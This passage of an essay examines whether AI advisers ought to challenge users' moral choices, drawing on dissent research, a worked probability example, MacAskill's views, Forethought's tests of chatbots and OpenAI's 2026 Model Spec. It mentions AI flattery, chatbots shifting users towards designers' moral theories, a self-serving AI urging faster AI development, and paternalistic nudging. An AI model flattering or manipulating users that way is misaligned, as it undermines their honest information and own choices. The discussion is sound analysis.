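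So people will take in opposing views when an AI presents those views as part of a statement the whole group could accept. But the AI searches for a statement that members will endorse, which doesn't test whether they are right. With the widow and her two children, it might well find wording that lets all three accept a larger share for the daughter. The statement would leave out the views of famine victims, because none of them wrote an opinion. An organiser could add a member to represent people outside the group, but assigning someone that role has a known problem.

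The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which the experimenters had asked someone to play *devil's advocate* by arguing against the majority. In a 2001 experiment, sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. In related work, the devil's advocate led people to think up further arguments for the view they already held. People seem to treat an assigned objection as something to overcome, whereas a sincere one makes them wonder what the dissenter has noticed.

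This is awkward for AI, because an adviser with instructions to find fault is a devil's advocate. It is also awkward for organisations that want to make dissent routine, since their usual method is to assign it. Part of the trouble is that an adviser who always objects gives no information by objecting. Suppose the widow thinks there is a 20% chance that her plan is a bad one. If her adviser objects to 90% of bad plans and 30% of good ones, then after an objection

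odds that the plan is bad = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.3) = 0.75

which is a probability of 43%. If it objects to every plan, the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. She could still learn from what the objection contains, but she has less reason to look at it closely.

An adviser's disagreements would therefore count for more if it agreed whenever it found no serious fault. Nemeth's experiments involved only humans, so they don't show whether people would take an AI's dissent as sincere. An AI could avoid this problem by passing on the objections of real people. A board could have an AI collect anonymous doubts from its staff before a vote, and the widow's AI could tell her how parents who chose equal halves felt about it later, both good and bad.

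### What developers and researchers propose

In the same interview, MacAskill describes a range of possible AIs, from a fully obedient tool to an agent that pursues only its own goals. He favours something in between, an AI with what he calls prosocial drives. If a user faced an ethical dilemma, such an AI would help her reflect on her values instead of working out what she most wants to hear. It would not promote one moral view, and he thinks it would be a mistake for today's AIs to declare that a particular moral theory, such as Kant's, is correct.

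*AI for decision advice*, from Forethought, where MacAskill works, compares this ideal with current systems. The author imagined important future decisions, wrote the advice an AI ought to give, and put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems often gave a detailed analysis instead of recognising that they knew too little to be helpful. The author wanted them to question more often how the person was making the decision, for instance whether they were consulting too few people or considering too few options. The systems also raised neglected ethical considerations less often than the author wanted. The test judged the systems against one person's idea of good advice, so it can't show that users would be better off with that advice. It does suggest that people who want this sort of challenge won't reliably get it unless they ask.

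In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the new version on five values. One is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and may take a side when asked.

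According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points. But it must not treat its guess about what users would decide as a decision they have made, since that would risk "paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

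This would clearly allow an AI to tell the widow about her daughter's lost pension, but it is less clear whether the AI should mention strangers. The angry email is an easy case, because nearly everyone can imagine being glad of the warning. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are this easy, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Users can change most of the rules, so someone who dislikes being questioned can probably tell the model to stop. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

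### Paternalism on a large scale

A serious objection to all these proposals is that they involve trying to improve people who haven't agreed to it. The widow asked how to divide $600,000 between her children, not whether her love for them was a bias. An adviser that raises the matter anyway is treating her as someone in need of improvement. Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, says many people get "the creeps" from the idea of an AI that weighs their request against a plan to make them better. They might not mind if they shared its maker's values, but otherwise they would wonder how each answer was meant to push them.

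A priest or a blunt friend can be paternalistic too, but their influence is limited, and they disagree with one another. Suppose that 10,000 human advisers each push people about 10 points too far on some moral question, in random and independent directions. Most of this cancels out, and the typical error in their average advice is

10 / √10,000 = 0.1 points

If one AI replaces all the human advisers and is wrong by 10 points, the whole population moves 10 points in the same direction. Human advisers' errors only partly cancel out, because they share many prejudices. But a few companies train the AIs that most people use, and MacAskill agrees with Wiblin that a handful of people inside those companies mainly decide what the AIs are like. Lyu and colleagues have already shown, using two chatbots, that a model can shift people towards whichever moral theory its designers pick.

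OpenAI cites a version of this worry as a reason for having its models follow instructions. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. It treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. Society could also stop correcting its moral errors. Lara and Deckers argue, following John Stuart Mill, that moral progress needs dissent, and that leaving moral decisions to a machine could preserve today's errors. Their argument concerns machines that decide for people, but an adviser that nudged everyone the same way would cause a milder form of the same problem.

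Users also could not easily tell a sincere moral appeal from a self-serving one. MacAskill gives the example of an AI that urges people to speed up AI development, citing important ethical reasons. This would be an obvious warning sign if its makers had given it no moral aims, but if they had, the AI might be doing just what they intended.

The fact that no adviser is neutral doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. An AI that helps the widow draft her plan for equal halves without comment has some influence on her, but it leaves in place a plan she chose. If a million advisers did the same, the people they advised would keep their many different plans.

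A better answer is to get the user's consent. If the widow turned on a challenging style herself, she has little reason to complain when it challenges her. But the people who would turn it on are probably those who need it least, and if it is on by default, leaving it on is only weak consent. Someone can also agree to have her values questioned without agreeing to the direction the questions take.

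Companies can publish the values they train into a model, as OpenAI does, and have the model tell users when it is raising something they didn't ask about. This lets critics and journalists catch a company that pushes its own morality, but it protects individual users much less. Few will read a long specification, and warning labels did not clearly reduce a flattering AI's influence when Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested them. A specification also describes how a company intends its model to behave, and the model may behave differently.

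The remaining reply is to have many advisers with different moral outlooks, so that no company's view prevails. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a similar arrangement, with a Catholic version, a utilitarian version and others. This would limit the damage any one maker could do, but users would choose the version that already shares their values. Lara and Deckers add that people who leave their moral decisions to rival systems may lose the chance of reaching agreement. A single service could show every user several outlooks side by side, which would make opposing views harder to avoid. But somebody would have to choose the outlooks, and users could still read them without reconsidering their own.

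I think the objection succeeds against an AI that tries to win people over to a moral view they didn't ask about. It is much weaker against one that asks a single question, explains why it is asking and accepts the answer. Forethought recommends roughly this, with the AI mentioning an ethical consideration without applying pressure. Once the will is drafted, the widow's AI might say that some people in her position also leave a share to charity, and ask whether she has thought about it. If she hasn't and doesn't want to, it should drop the subject. MacAskill's condition that an AI's moral outlook be broad and uncontroversial would make this safer still, but it would also tend to stop the AI from asking about moral errors that nearly everyone shares.
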